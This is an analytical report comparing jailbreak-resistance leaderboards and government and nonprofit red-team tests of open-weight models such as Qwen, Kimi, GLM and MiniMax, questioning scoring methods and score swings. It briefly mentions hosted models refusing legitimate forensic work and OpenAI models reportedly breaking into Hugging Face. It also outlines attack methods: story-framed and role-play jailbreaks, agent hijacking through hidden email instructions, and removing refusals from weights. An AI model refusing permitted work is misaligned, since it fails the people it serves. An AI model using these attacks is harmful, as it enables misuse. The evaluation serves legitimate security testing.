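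The weights are hard to choose, and they can change which model ranks higher. For example, suppose two models face equal numbers of profanity and malware prompts. Model A fails on 20% of the profanity prompts and 2% of the malware prompts, while model B fails on 4% and 8%. B has the lower ASR, 6% against 11%. If a malware failure counts five times as much as a profanity failure, A has the lower weighted rate, 5.0% against 7.3%. They tie when malware counts about 2.7 times as much. Nearly everyone would agree that malware is worse than profanity, but they could still disagree about whether it's twice as bad or five times as bad.

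Weighting by complexity is harder to defend than weighting by severity, because once an attack is online, anyone can copy it in seconds, even if it took a researcher months to invent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which the nonprofit FAR.AI explains its ranking of closed models, found that some successful jailbreaks used parts that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. If CASI gives a model credit for falling only to elaborate attacks, that credit should shrink as the attacks spread, but F5 doesn't say whether it does.

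FAR.AI's own measure avoids the problem because it is in dollars, which a buyer can understand without knowing how test results were weighted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks, and estimates how much an attacker would spend to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such attack and put the cost above $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, and an expert could do better.

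Unweighted rates aren't neutral either. If a third of the prompts in an attack set ask for profanity, profanity makes up a third of the score, whether or not anyone intended it. Cisco says it chose its prompts partly for their high success rates. Outsiders usually can't check whether the attacks succeeded because the prompts are private, so vendors' claim that anyone can check an unweighted rate is true only of the arithmetic.

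Vendors could weight their results and still let readers check the calculation. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a method for rating individual flaws, lists a number for each factor, such as 0.85 for an attack that works over a network and 0.20 for one that needs physical access, so readers can dispute the values. Enkrypt's odd treatment of CBRN is likewise visible only because the company published its weights. People outside F5 couldn't tell if CASI contained something just as strange.

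Publishing the weight for a broad class such as "malware, plain text" would give very little away. F5 might object that developers could game the index by training against whatever counts most, but that is a reason to keep the prompts private, and a good one. If F5 still wanted to keep its formula secret, it could publish the success rates for plain and complex attacks alongside each CASI, as CalypsoAI did for its two imaginary models.

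## What the leaderboards report for Qwen, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and other open models

F5 is the main public source of scores for these four families. On its CASI index, the newest open-weight models from Qwen and MiniMax score around 90, while GLM-5.2 scores under 50. F5's figure for Kimi, 32.06, dates from August 2025, and Moonshot has released several versions since.

Two smaller firms provide some of the missing results. CL Security Labs publishes a "breach rate", the share of its attacks that succeeded against a model. Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI* gives the share of jailbreaks that each model resisted in November 2025. The table marks scores as history if they date from 2025 or if the same tester has since scored a newer version of the model.

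| Family | Version | Tester | Measure | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen 3.8-Max (probably closed) | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | November 2026 | 92.31 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | August 2026 | 93.18 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | F5 Labs | ARS, higher is safer | August 2026 | 84.69 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | CL Security Labs | Breach rate, lower is safer | 2026 | 1.9% |
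| Qwen | Qwen 3 VL 32B | Holistic AI | Jailbreaks resisted, higher is safer | November 2025 (history) | 84% |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B | Holistic AI | Jailbreaks resisted, higher is safer | November 2025 (history) | 32% |
| Kimi | K2.5, four-bit copy | CL Security Labs | Breach rate, lower is safer | 2026 | 4.1% |
| Kimi | K2 0905 | Holistic AI | Jailbreaks resisted, higher is safer | November 2025 (history) | 42% |
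| Kimi | K2 | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | August 2025 (history) | 32.06 |
| GLM | GLM-5.2 | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | July 2026 | 46.58 |
| GLM | GLM-5 | CL Security Labs | Breach rate, lower is safer | 2026 | 4.3% |
| GLM | GLM-5 | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | March 2026 (history) | 37.56 |
| MiniMax | M3 | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | August 2026 | 89.79 |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | F5 Labs | ARS, higher is safer | August 2026 | 83.09 |
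| MiniMax | M2.5 | CL Security Labs | Breach rate, lower is safer | 2026 | 4.1% |
| MiniMax | M2 | Holistic AI | Jailbreaks resisted, higher is safer | November 2025 (history) | 100% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron | Nemotron-3 Ultra | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | August 2026 | 94.65 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | F5 Labs | ARS, higher is safer | August 2026 | 86.27 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | June 2026 | 64.33 |
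| Microsoft Phi | Phi-4 | F5 Labs | ARS, higher is safer | August 2026 | 86.14 |
| Xiaomi MiMo | MiMo-V2.5 | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | July 2026 | 73.80 |
| Google Gemma | Gemma 3 27B | F5 Labs | CASI, higher is safer | April 2025 (history) | 55.25 |

### Qwen

Qwen 3.8-Max may not be an open model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as available only through a hosted API. It lists GLM-5.2 as having open weights. If Alibaba also withheld the weights of 3.8-Max, F5's top ten for November 2026 had no open-weight models.

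Nemotron-3 Ultra, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax M3 were the three open models in F5 Labs' August top ten. All three scored above 89.15, the score that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tenth in November, and Nemotron's 94.65 would have placed second in November. They are missing from November's top ten because either their scores fell in the autumn or F5 Labs stopped including them, and F5 Labs doesn't explain which.

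The best evidence for someone who wants to download a Qwen model is Qwen3.5-397B's score of 93.18. The smaller Qwen3.5 models may be less resistant. In an article on Chinese open-weight models, F5 Labs gives July 2026 CASI scores of 58 for the 4B model, 53 for the 27B and 31 for the 122B. The 397B scored 81.13 that month. F5 Labs also places "various Qwen models" in the 60s and 70s in the same article, but none of these four scores falls in that range. The 122B scored 91.03 in May and 31 in July, so at least one of those results probably reflects a problem with the test.

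The three smaller models scored very well on ARS that July, from 88 to 91. F5 concludes that a model can resist a long agentic attack and still fall to common jailbreaks. That's possible, but it would be odd for an autonomous attacker that can try many approaches to miss weaknesses that ordinary prompts expose. The results may also differ because the two tests used different hosts, settings or attack goals.

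Earlier Qwen models scored poorly. In April 2025, F5 Labs gave QwQ, a reasoning model, a CASI of 22.76, and that September the highest score it gave any Qwen model was 63. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) also reports outside researchers' results for an attack that hides a harmful procedure in a short story and asks for a literary analysis. Across 26 models from nine providers, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average. It succeeded most often against Qwen3 Max (94%) and least often against Claude Haiku 4.5 (35%).

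F5 takes these results as evidence that CASI is a valid measure, because the models that best resist the story attack also lead F5's board. Qwen's results fit this pattern less well. The Qwen family tied with Llama as the least resistant, at 91%, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked sixth on the board in July, the month F5 added this attack to its tests. Alibaba may have improved its safety training between the two generations, or the new attack may have had little effect on the index because it was one of many.

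### MiniMax, GLM and Kimi

MiniMax has the most consistent record of the three on F5's boards. M2.5 scored 86.44 on CASI in April 2026 and M3 scored 89.79 in August. On ARS, M2, M2.5 and M2.7 scored 84.09, 85.41 and 83.09, which are close enough to count as equal.

The older M2 is harder to rank. F5 Labs gives it a CASI score of "about 80" alongside scores from July 2026. That score would have ranked seventh on July's leaderboard, where MiMo-V2.5 was tenth with 73.80, but M2 wasn't listed. The article's chart is "forward filled", meaning that F5 carries a model's last score into months without a new one. M2's score was probably carried forward from an earlier month, and if so, it came from an older set of attacks.

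F5 scores GLM low for security and high for capability. In March 2026, GLM-5 had the second-highest capability score of any model F5 tracked, 49.8 against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, but its security score (CASI) was 37.56 against Claude's 96.61. In July, F5 Labs described GLM-5.2 as freely available, highly capable and weakly secured, and contrasted it with Nemotron. F5 Labs (2026) also tested GLM-5.1 in May. It didn't make the top ten, so it presumably scored below the tenth-place score of 87.11.

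A model that refuses less can also be useful to defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with hosted models, but they refused legitimate forensic requests. According to F5 Labs, Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the logs, which also kept the data in-house. CASI scores do not reflect this usefulness.

The evidence on Kimi is the thinnest. Moonshot's K2 scored 32.06 in August 2025, below Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 50.97 and Qwen3-30B at 58.33 in the same month. No Kimi model appears in F5's monthly top tens from then until August 2026, or in November's. F5's article on Chinese models gives no number for Kimi-K2-Instruct and says only that it scores about the same as the more robust DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.60 in November 2025, so a comparable score would be more than double K2's score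 from August 2025. The article also praises Kimi K3 for finding 19 vulnerabilities in the Redis database, but this does not measure its resistance to jailbreaks.

### How other open models compare

On CASI, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra was slightly ahead of the best Qwen and MiniMax models in August 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b last made the top ten in June, when it scored 64.33, well behind Qwen3.5-397B at 77.58.

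The order changes on ARS, where gpt-oss-120b scored 86.27 and Phi-4 86.14 in August, both ahead of Qwen3.5-397B and the two versions of MiniMax M2.7. F5's two boards therefore ranked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B in opposite orders, although the two models were less than two points apart on ARS. Half of the ARS top ten had open weights that month, compared with three of the ten on CASI.

F5's scores for Google's Gemma models are mostly old. Gemma 3 27B scored 55.25 on CASI in April 2025, and two Gemma 4 models that F5 tested in May 2026 did not make the top ten.

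Nemotron-3 Ultra entered the July board at 83.68, making it the best open-weight model on that board. F5 Labs wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so high on CASI, but its own archive lists higher scores for Phi-4 (94.25 in February 2025), MiniMax M2.5 (86.44 in April 2026) and Qwen3.5-397B (92.37 in May).

Having open weights doesn't explain a low score. In July, the lowest CASI score F5 gave any of the latest flagship models was 16.25, for xAI's Grok 4.3, which is closed. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored almost three times as high.

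### Holistic AI's test of November 2025

Holistic AI sent each model about 300 prompts. It reports two rates, where higher is safer: a safe-response rate for harmful or borderline prompts, and a jailbreak-resistance rate for prompt injection and role-play attacks.

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Over 99% | 100% |
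| GPT-4.5 | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |

Holistic AI introduces its test by discussing DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, and Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, names both among the models it examined. But the DeepSeek score is for v3.2 Exp, a later model, and the two Qwen scores are for a model that also reads images and for QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model. "Claude 4.5" could refer to more than one model, since Anthropic sold several sizes under that number.

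The models differed much more in resisting jailbreaks than in responding safely to plain harmful requests. Jailbreak resistance ranged from 32% to 100%, while safe-response rates on the plain requests ranged from 81% to over 99%. QwQ-32B responded safely to 87% of the plain requests but resisted fewer than a third of the jailbreaks, so a company that tested it with only plain requests would badly underestimate the risk.

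Holistic AI adds that role-play and "movie scene" jailbreaks worked on Kimi and Qwen models more than 70% of the time. Across all jailbreaks, the success rate was 58% for Kimi and 68% for QwQ, so other kinds of attack must have worked less often. The other Qwen model's overall rate was only 16%, so the claim about Qwen models probably applies only to QwQ.

MiniMax got a perfect score for jailbreak resistance in Holistic AI's test, three points ahead of GPT-4.5. Kerravala wrote in a subtitle that one Chinese model matches or beats Claude and GPT. MiniMax's lead over GPT-4.5 may be a single prompt, because Holistic AI doesn't disclose how many of its 300 prompts were jailbreaks, and the rounded percentages would fit a set as small as 31. A model that resists 31 out of 31 attacks could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, while the limit for one that resists 300 out of 300 would be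 about 1%.

The gap between MiniMax and Kimi is far too large to be luck, even with only 31 prompts. Holistic AI's conclusion that safety varies widely among Chinese models is therefore sound, and it is a reason not to base purchasing rules only on the developer's country. The evidence that MiniMax M2 is as safe as Claude is much weaker, because a test on which both models score perfectly can't measure any difference between them.

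### Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Promptfoo

Cisco's leaderboard includes five Qwen models, three each from GLM and MiniMax, and two from Kimi. It also has four gpt-oss models, four Nemotrons and three Gemmas. The leaderboard gives current scores for all of these, but press and blog accounts of the ranking mostly name closed models.

At the launch in March 2026, according to Ortiz, models from Anthropic and OpenAI filled the top ten. Two Mistral models came last, and the bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Cohere, Qwen and xAI. Ortiz doesn't mention Kimi, GLM or MiniMax. If Cisco had already tested them, they probably ranked in the middle, though Ortiz may not have named every company in the bottom ten.

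Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* reports that the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 led with 93.3, the average of its scores on single messages (97.8) and conversations (88.8). GPT-5.4, also closed, averaged 86.3, and most of the points it lost were in conversations.

By the same formula, all the open models in Cisco's 2025 study would score below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The best two, Gemma-3-1B and gpt-oss-20b, would score 79 and 77. Those scores are "Good" on Sambamoorthy and colleagues' scale, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are "Excellent". The attacks may have changed since Cisco's study, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

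Cisco's selection from the four families was also older than F5's by August 2026. Its newest models from them were Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and several versions of Qwen3. It had no Qwen3.5 model, although it had closed models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5. Qwen could therefore be in Cisco's bottom ten and sixth on F5's board without either company being wrong, because they had tested different generations.

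Enkrypt AI highlights one model on the front page of its leaderboard. In September 2025 it named Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from early 2024, as both the safest model and the one with the best ratio of performance to risk. This highlight gives buyers no information about Qwen, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax.

As of October 2025, Promptfoo's own reports cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, Phi-4 Multimodal and DeepSeek R1. None covers Qwen, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax. Other people can run Promptfoo's open-source tool on those models and publish "Promptfoo results". Those scores are the tester's own findings, since the tester chooses the plugins, the system prompt and the host.

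### How far the vendors agree

F5 and Cisco both published top-ten lists in March 2026, and neither list included an open-weight model. Both ranked GPT-5.2 seventh and GPT-5 Nano ninth. Claude models took the other eight places on Cisco's list and seven on F5's, where GPT-5.1 was tenth.

Cisco and F5 agreed on which models were in the top group, even though they attack and score models differently. Their exact rankings matched less well. Cisco ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first and F5 ranked it fifth, but only about 1.5 CASI points separated F5's top five, so the difference in rank means very little.

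The leaderboards also agree that Mistral's models are among the least resistant to jailbreaks. The three that F5 Labs added to its leaderboard in August 2025 averaged 13.36, and Mistral models took the last two places on Cisco's seven months later. Mistral also had the worst results in the 2025 study by Chang and colleagues.

Open models in the middle of the leaderboards are harder to compare because vendors rarely test the same versions. The table lists four groups of three models that two vendors both scored, with each group ordered from safest to least safe. In the second row, Holistic AI tested a slightly later version of Kimi K2 than F5 did.

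| First vendor's order | Second vendor's order |
|---|---|
| F5 Labs, CASI: Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 | CL Security Labs: Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 |
| F5 Labs, CASI: MiniMax M2, Kimi K2, QwQ | Holistic AI: MiniMax M2, Kimi K2, QwQ |
| F5 Labs, ARS: Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B | Chang and colleagues, multi-turn: gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Chang and colleagues, multi-turn: gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-32B | Lakera, b3: gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-32B |

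Each group contains three pairs of models, for twelve pairs in all. The vendors agree on the order of eleven, whereas random rankings would agree on about six. They disagree only on whether Phi-4 or gpt-oss-20b ranks first in their group, where both vendors rank Llama last.

This agreement is encouraging, but F5's scores within a row come from different months, and its attacks change every month. Some of the agreement is also accidental. CL Security Labs ranked MiniMax M2.5 ahead of GLM-5, at 4.1% against 4.3%, but those rates represent about 18 successes in 434 attacks and 10 in 230, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. Even Qwen's lead, at 1.9%, could be due to chance.

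F5 and CL Security Labs both ranked MiniMax M2.5 above GLM-5, but F5 put the gap at 49 points, while CL Security Labs found almost none. A buyer who relied on F5 would therefore reject GLM-5, even though CL Security Labs' results would let them choose between the two models on price.

The other evidence on GLM is closer to CL Security Labs' view than to F5's. GLM-4.5-Air ranked in the middle on both Cisco's and Lakera's tests, ahead of Qwen3-32B. It is older and smaller than GLM-5, so F5 could still be right, but nobody else has found GLM to be especially weak.

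Kimi's results depend heavily on the version. F5, Holistic AI and SPLX found the original K2 or its September 2025 update easy to jailbreak, at least without a system prompt. Lakera found K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, to be the most secure open-weight model in its benchmark, and CL Security Labs gave K2.5 the same score as MiniMax M2.5. Moonshot may have improved its safety training, or the reasoning may have helped. Either way, a poor 2025 score for K2 is weak evidence against a current Kimi model.

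For a buyer, the best-supported grouping puts Claude models at the top wherever vendors test them. More than one vendor's results place Qwen3.5-397B and recent MiniMax models near the top of the open-weight group. Qwen3 and the original Kimi K2 are weaker. GLM's position is disputed, and there is too little evidence to place the newest Kimi models.

### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not sell guardrails. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, the same month as F5's score of 46.58 for the model. The assessment compares GLM-5.2 with Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 and several closed American models.

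CAISI was unusually careful about the set-up. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers in FP8, an eight-bit format, because Z.ai seems to serve the model to customers that way. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, with reasoning at its maximum. It then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two capability tests to check that it had configured the model correctly. None of the vendors describes a check like this for its leaderboard.

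The first security test measured agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. The model acted as an office assistant with access to simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, in which CAISI hid an attacker's instructions. For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most successful of 31 publicly available attacks, then measured that attack's success on a separate set. This is a stricter test than averaging over all 31 attacks, and it reflects the fact that a real attacker would also keep whatever worked.

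None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, in five independent runs on a single task. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

CAISI also sent 30 clearly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both cases. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, perhaps because it responded to the disguise as well as the question. A judge that records only whether a model complied would miss this loss of detail.

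GLM-5.2 did worse when the harmful purpose was less obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never refused in sessions of up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, with or without a jailbreak, although less often than the other Chinese models.

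These results support the vendors' general finding that most open models resist attacks less well than the best closed ones. Part of the gap comes from filters, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' safeguards on and the open models with no added filters, to match how people would use each kind. This compares the products fairly but overstates the difference between the models themselves.

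CAISI's results only partly support F5's harsher view of GLM-5.2. The two rankings are compatible, because CAISI compared GLM with Kimi and DeepSeek, not with the Qwen and MiniMax models that scored higher on CASI. But F5 Labs cited GLM-5.2 as its example of open models shipping with "no guardrails", and the model clearly has some, since it refuses most malicious cyber requests even when the tester picks the best of 30 jailbreaks.

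The attacks could explain much of the difference. F5 adds new methods every month, while CAISI's jailbreaks were public and Z.ai could have trained against them. F5's index, CASI, also takes off more points when a simple attack succeeds. If GLM-5.2 answers many undisguised harmful questions, as it did in biology, it would lose many points on CASI but still look robust in a test of how many more harmful answers jailbreaks produce. F5 could check this by publishing GLM-5.2's results for plain and disguised requests separately.

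CAISI didn't test multi-turn jailbreaks, and it used only 30 cyber requests, so each one counts for more than three percentage points. It therefore calls GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models. For a company that wants an open model to handle email and documents, the hijacking test is still more relevant than CASI, and GLM-5.2 did well on it.

### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

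FAR.AI, a nonprofit, doesn't sell guardrails either. To estimate the price of a universal jailbreak, it tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts that its software built by combining known jailbreak techniques.

The four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are all closed, so the results offer no direct evidence about Qwen, Kimi, GLM or MiniMax, but they do provide an independent check on how the vendors rank the closed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300, and $24 was enough to break Grok in the cyber field alone. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack.

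F5 placed the same companies in the same two groups that summer, mostly based on different model versions. Claude Fable 5 led its August board with 98.01, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, scored 90.56. Grok 4.3 had scored 16.25 in July, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 64.44 in March. Cisco also had xAI models in its bottom ten. Three testers using different attacks and scoring methods agree on the groups, so it is less likely that F5's and Cisco's products drive this part of their rankings.

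For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a high price doesn't mean a model is secure.

An open-weight model would be difficult to add to this leaderboard. FAR.AI measures a model's refusals together with the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring, and anyone who runs the weights privately can leave those safeguards out. They can also edit the weights to remove the refusals (abliteration). CAISI tested only unmodified models and notes that its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them. The price of breaking an open model would be the price of the cheaper method, either finding a jailbreak or removing the refusals. Once somebody has posted an edited copy online, others can skip the editing and download it.

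## How stable the scores and rankings are

F5's low opinion of GLM-5.2 is based on the model's CASI score of 46.58 in July 2026. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports a score of 74.65 a month later and gives no reason for the change. The weights were already public in July, so Z.ai can't have made the downloadable model safer in between, and something about the test must have changed.

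GLM-5.2's August score of 74.65 narrows F5's disagreement with CL Security Labs and CAISI, which hadn't found GLM models especially weak. That score would have ranked tenth on F5's July board, but it ranked only 24th of 31 in August because other models' scores had risen too.

A model's score can change without its rank changing, and vice versa. F5's archive is the best record of both, with monthly tables going back to February 2025.

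### Scores move more than places

Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are public, shows the difference well. These are its results from F5 Labs:

| Month in 2026 | CASI | Place | Score of the model in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 92.37 | 5th | 87.11 |
| June | 77.58 | 5th | 64.33 |
| July | 81.13 | 6th | 73.80 |
| August | 93.18 | 6th | 89.79 |

A company that required a CASI of at least 80 would have approved this model in May, rejected it in June and approved it again in July, while one that accepted any model in the top six would have approved it in all three months.

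A larger shift of the same kind occurred between February and March 2025. All eleven models on both lists lost points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The losses ranged from 1.31 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 54.03 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o-mini fell from 73.08 to 24.25.

Eight of those models scored within 2.3 points of one another in February. In March the same eight were spread over 53 points, in much the same order (a correlation of 0.86), so February's small gaps evidently reflected some real differences. The gaps could have widened because of a new formula or because of harder attacks that only the strongest models resisted.

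Rankings change when stronger models arrive. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from second in February 2025 to tenth that December, behind nine models that had not been on the February list.

### The dip of June and July 2026

All seven models that made the top ten in both May and June 2026 lost points in June. The chart in F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* shows the same decline. Scores went back up in August. The pattern is clearer in each model's shortfall, which is 100 minus its score. The table covers the eight models for which F5's boards and notes give scores in both July and August.

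| Model | Weights | July CASI | August CASI | August shortfall as a share of July's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 93.08 | 97.62 | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 92.54 | 97.40 | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Open | 83.68 | 94.65 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 82.68 | 92.37 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 81.13 | 93.18 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Closed | 76.08 | 91.68 | 35% |
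| GLM-5.2 | Open | 46.58 | 74.65 | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 16.25 | 70.28 | 35% |

Six of the eight shortfalls shrank to almost exactly the same fraction of their original size, about a third. The six models come from five developers. It's very unlikely that all five made their models safer in the same month by such similar proportions, especially as two of the models have public weights.

The June scores look like the same change in reverse. The shortfalls of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-122B grew to 2.9 to 3.0 times their May size. Claude Haiku 4.5's grew by a factor of 3.8, while Qwen3.5-27B's and GPT-5.4 Mini's grew less. By August, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a point of their May scores.

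F5 Labs probably made its test about three times as harsh in June and reversed the change in August. Tripling the points deducted for each successful attack would triple the points every model loses, and removing many attacks that every model resists would have much the same effect. F5 Labs documents neither change. Its June commentary describes the Qwen3.5 family as "surrendering ten to eighteen points each", as if the models had got worse.

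On this reading, July's scores aren't comparable with those from spring or August. August's scores are a fairer comparison with spring's, because the models that F5 tested in both periods scored about the same each time. GLM-5.2's August score was twice the 37.56 that GLM-5 scored in March, while its July score of 46.58 makes the improvement look small.

Qwen3.5-122B scored 73.31 in June, but F5's article on Chinese open-weight models lists it at 31 in July. The 397B version gained points that month, so a harsher scale doesn't explain all the changes in scores.

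The dip also weakens a claim F5 made at the end of May. Comparing scores from February to May, F5 argued that frontier models are stable and challengers are not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed within 1.98 points, and six dated Claude releases had each moved by less than 2.5. But some of the stability at the top comes from being close to the end of the scale. A model that scores 98 doubles its shortfall from 100 by losing just two points. In June, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost fewer than 5 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost almost 15, although Haiku's shortfall grew more in proportion.

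### When one model moves and the others don't

MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 86.44 in April 2026 to 57.09 in May, according to F5. The score of Grok 4.20, a closed model, fell from 89.61 to 68.64. The six models that stayed in the top ten moved by less than 3 points each, so a harsher scale can't explain the drops this time.

In May, F5 added an attack called BiasJailbreak, which repeats a harmful request with different demographic groups in it and looks for the wording that gets an answer. The new attack alone probably doesn't explain M2.5's drop to 57.09. If the index is a weighted average, the new prompts would have had to make up about a third of it to cause that drop, even if M2.5 failed every one. The other models would also have needed to resist nearly all of them. In the research behind the attack, changing the group changed the success rate against GPT-4o by only 16% to 20%.

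The changes in MiniMax M2.5's scores seem more likely to come from a different host, chat template, precision or filter than from the model itself, because a release with fixed weights varies only through randomness in its replies. F5 attributes the volatility to the M2.5 release because the older MiniMax M2 stayed within 6.5 points over the four months. F5 could test this by running April's prompts again on its own copy of the M2.5 weights.

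The largest change in the archive was Grok 4's rise from 3.32 in August 2025, the lowest CASI that CalypsoAI had ever recorded, to 76.06 in October. F5 Labs doesn't mention the rise in its October commentary. xAI may have changed the service, but the August test could equally have gone wrong.

GPT-5.5 gained 13 points between June and July 2026, which F5 called the month's most dramatic improvement. The two rows seem to describe different settings of the model, perhaps with more reasoning in July, which would explain the gain. GPT-5.5's capability score also rose by 12 points that month, while those of the five other models on both boards fell by 6 to 8, and its implied price went from 10 to 35.

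### Which causes F5 documents

At least six things can move a score from one month to the next.

| Possible cause | Can it move an open model's score? | What F5 or CalypsoAI has documented |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks | Yes | Named additions in many months |
| Changed formula | Yes | A general statement that the score would go through versions |
| Changed judge | Yes | Nothing |
| Changed host or settings | Yes | The source of each model in February 2025, and some settings in model names |
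| Chance | Yes | No margins of error on the boards |
| Silent update by the developer | Only if the developer also runs the service under test | A general explanation and a few named cases |

New attacks are the best-documented cause of score changes, but their effect is smaller than F5's commentary suggests. CalypsoAI attributed the 12.5% fall in its average score in August 2025 to new prompts. The average for the eight models on both the July and August boards fell only 4.5%, and the largest drop among them, for Llama 3.1 405B, was about 10%. Models below the top ten may have fallen further. CalypsoAI also added some very low-scoring models that month, including Grok 4 at 3.32 and three from Mistral that averaged 13.36. If CalypsoAI counted them, the average would have dropped even with the old prompts.

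In June 2025 CalypsoAI misread an average taken over a changing group of models. It reported that the average had risen by about 7% and suggested that developers were taking security more seriously, but five of the seven models on both the May and June boards had lost points. In July it acknowledged that adding Claude 4 Sonnet had skewed the scores. It then said that the latest attack had lowered every model's score, although half of the ten models on its board had gained points.

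F5 Labs' *Fallacy Failure Attack* (2025) describes a method that F5 added to its leaderboard tests that November, which asks a model for a deliberately wrong answer to try to get the correct one. Four of the six models on both the October and November leaderboards scored higher in November. One of them, GPT-5, rose from 78.96 to 80.31 and from eighth place to seventh, although F5 wrote in its commentary that it "drops to 7th place following reduced security in the latest cycle".

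Changes to the formula are harder to trace. In March 2025, CalypsoAI promised to release a new version of the leaderboard whenever it updated its attack database or its security score. The next month it asked readers to include the version number when quoting any figure. The archive now labels its tables only by month, and F5 doesn't mark any month as the start of a new formula.

### Silent updates and open weights

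F5's most common explanation is that developers change models without renaming them. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) points out that a provider can alter a system prompt, a classifier or another safety control while customers keep using the same model name. F5 therefore advises companies to retest after any such change and calls its scores "comparative measures, not permanent safety certifications".

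A closed model's score may change because its developer has revised the model. In April 2025, CalypsoAI said that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had received revisions that seemed to add safeguards. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 24 to 41, which is consistent with added safeguards, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's score stayed at 27.

F5 sometimes credits developers for score gains that may come from a fault in its own data. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored 81.98 and 85.80 in January 2026, fell to the low-to-mid 50s in February, and rose about 30 points to the mid-to-high 80s by April. F5 Labs' *CASI Leaderboard Shifts, Developer Role Attack, and Three Concerning Incidents* says that several providers have shown that security can improve after release "through sustained investment". But the April scores were mostly a return to January's levels, so the February drop needs explaining more than the later rise.

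Silent updates can't explain a change in a downloaded model's score, because a company that already has the weights keeps the same files even if the developer uploads corrected ones under the same name. Such updates can affect an open model's score only when the tester reaches the model through the developer's own service, where the developer can add or remove a filter. The score then describes the service, so the change doesn't apply to anyone who runs the weights privately. F5 no longer publishes where it gets each model, so readers can't tell which of its open-model scores come from a developer's service.

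Testers can use an open model to check whether a leaderboard's test has changed, as long as they keep the model's files and settings fixed. Phi-4's CASI score fell from 94.25 in February 2025 to 76.20 in December. Microsoft's weights had not changed, so the 18-point fall came from a change in the test or in how F5 ran the model.

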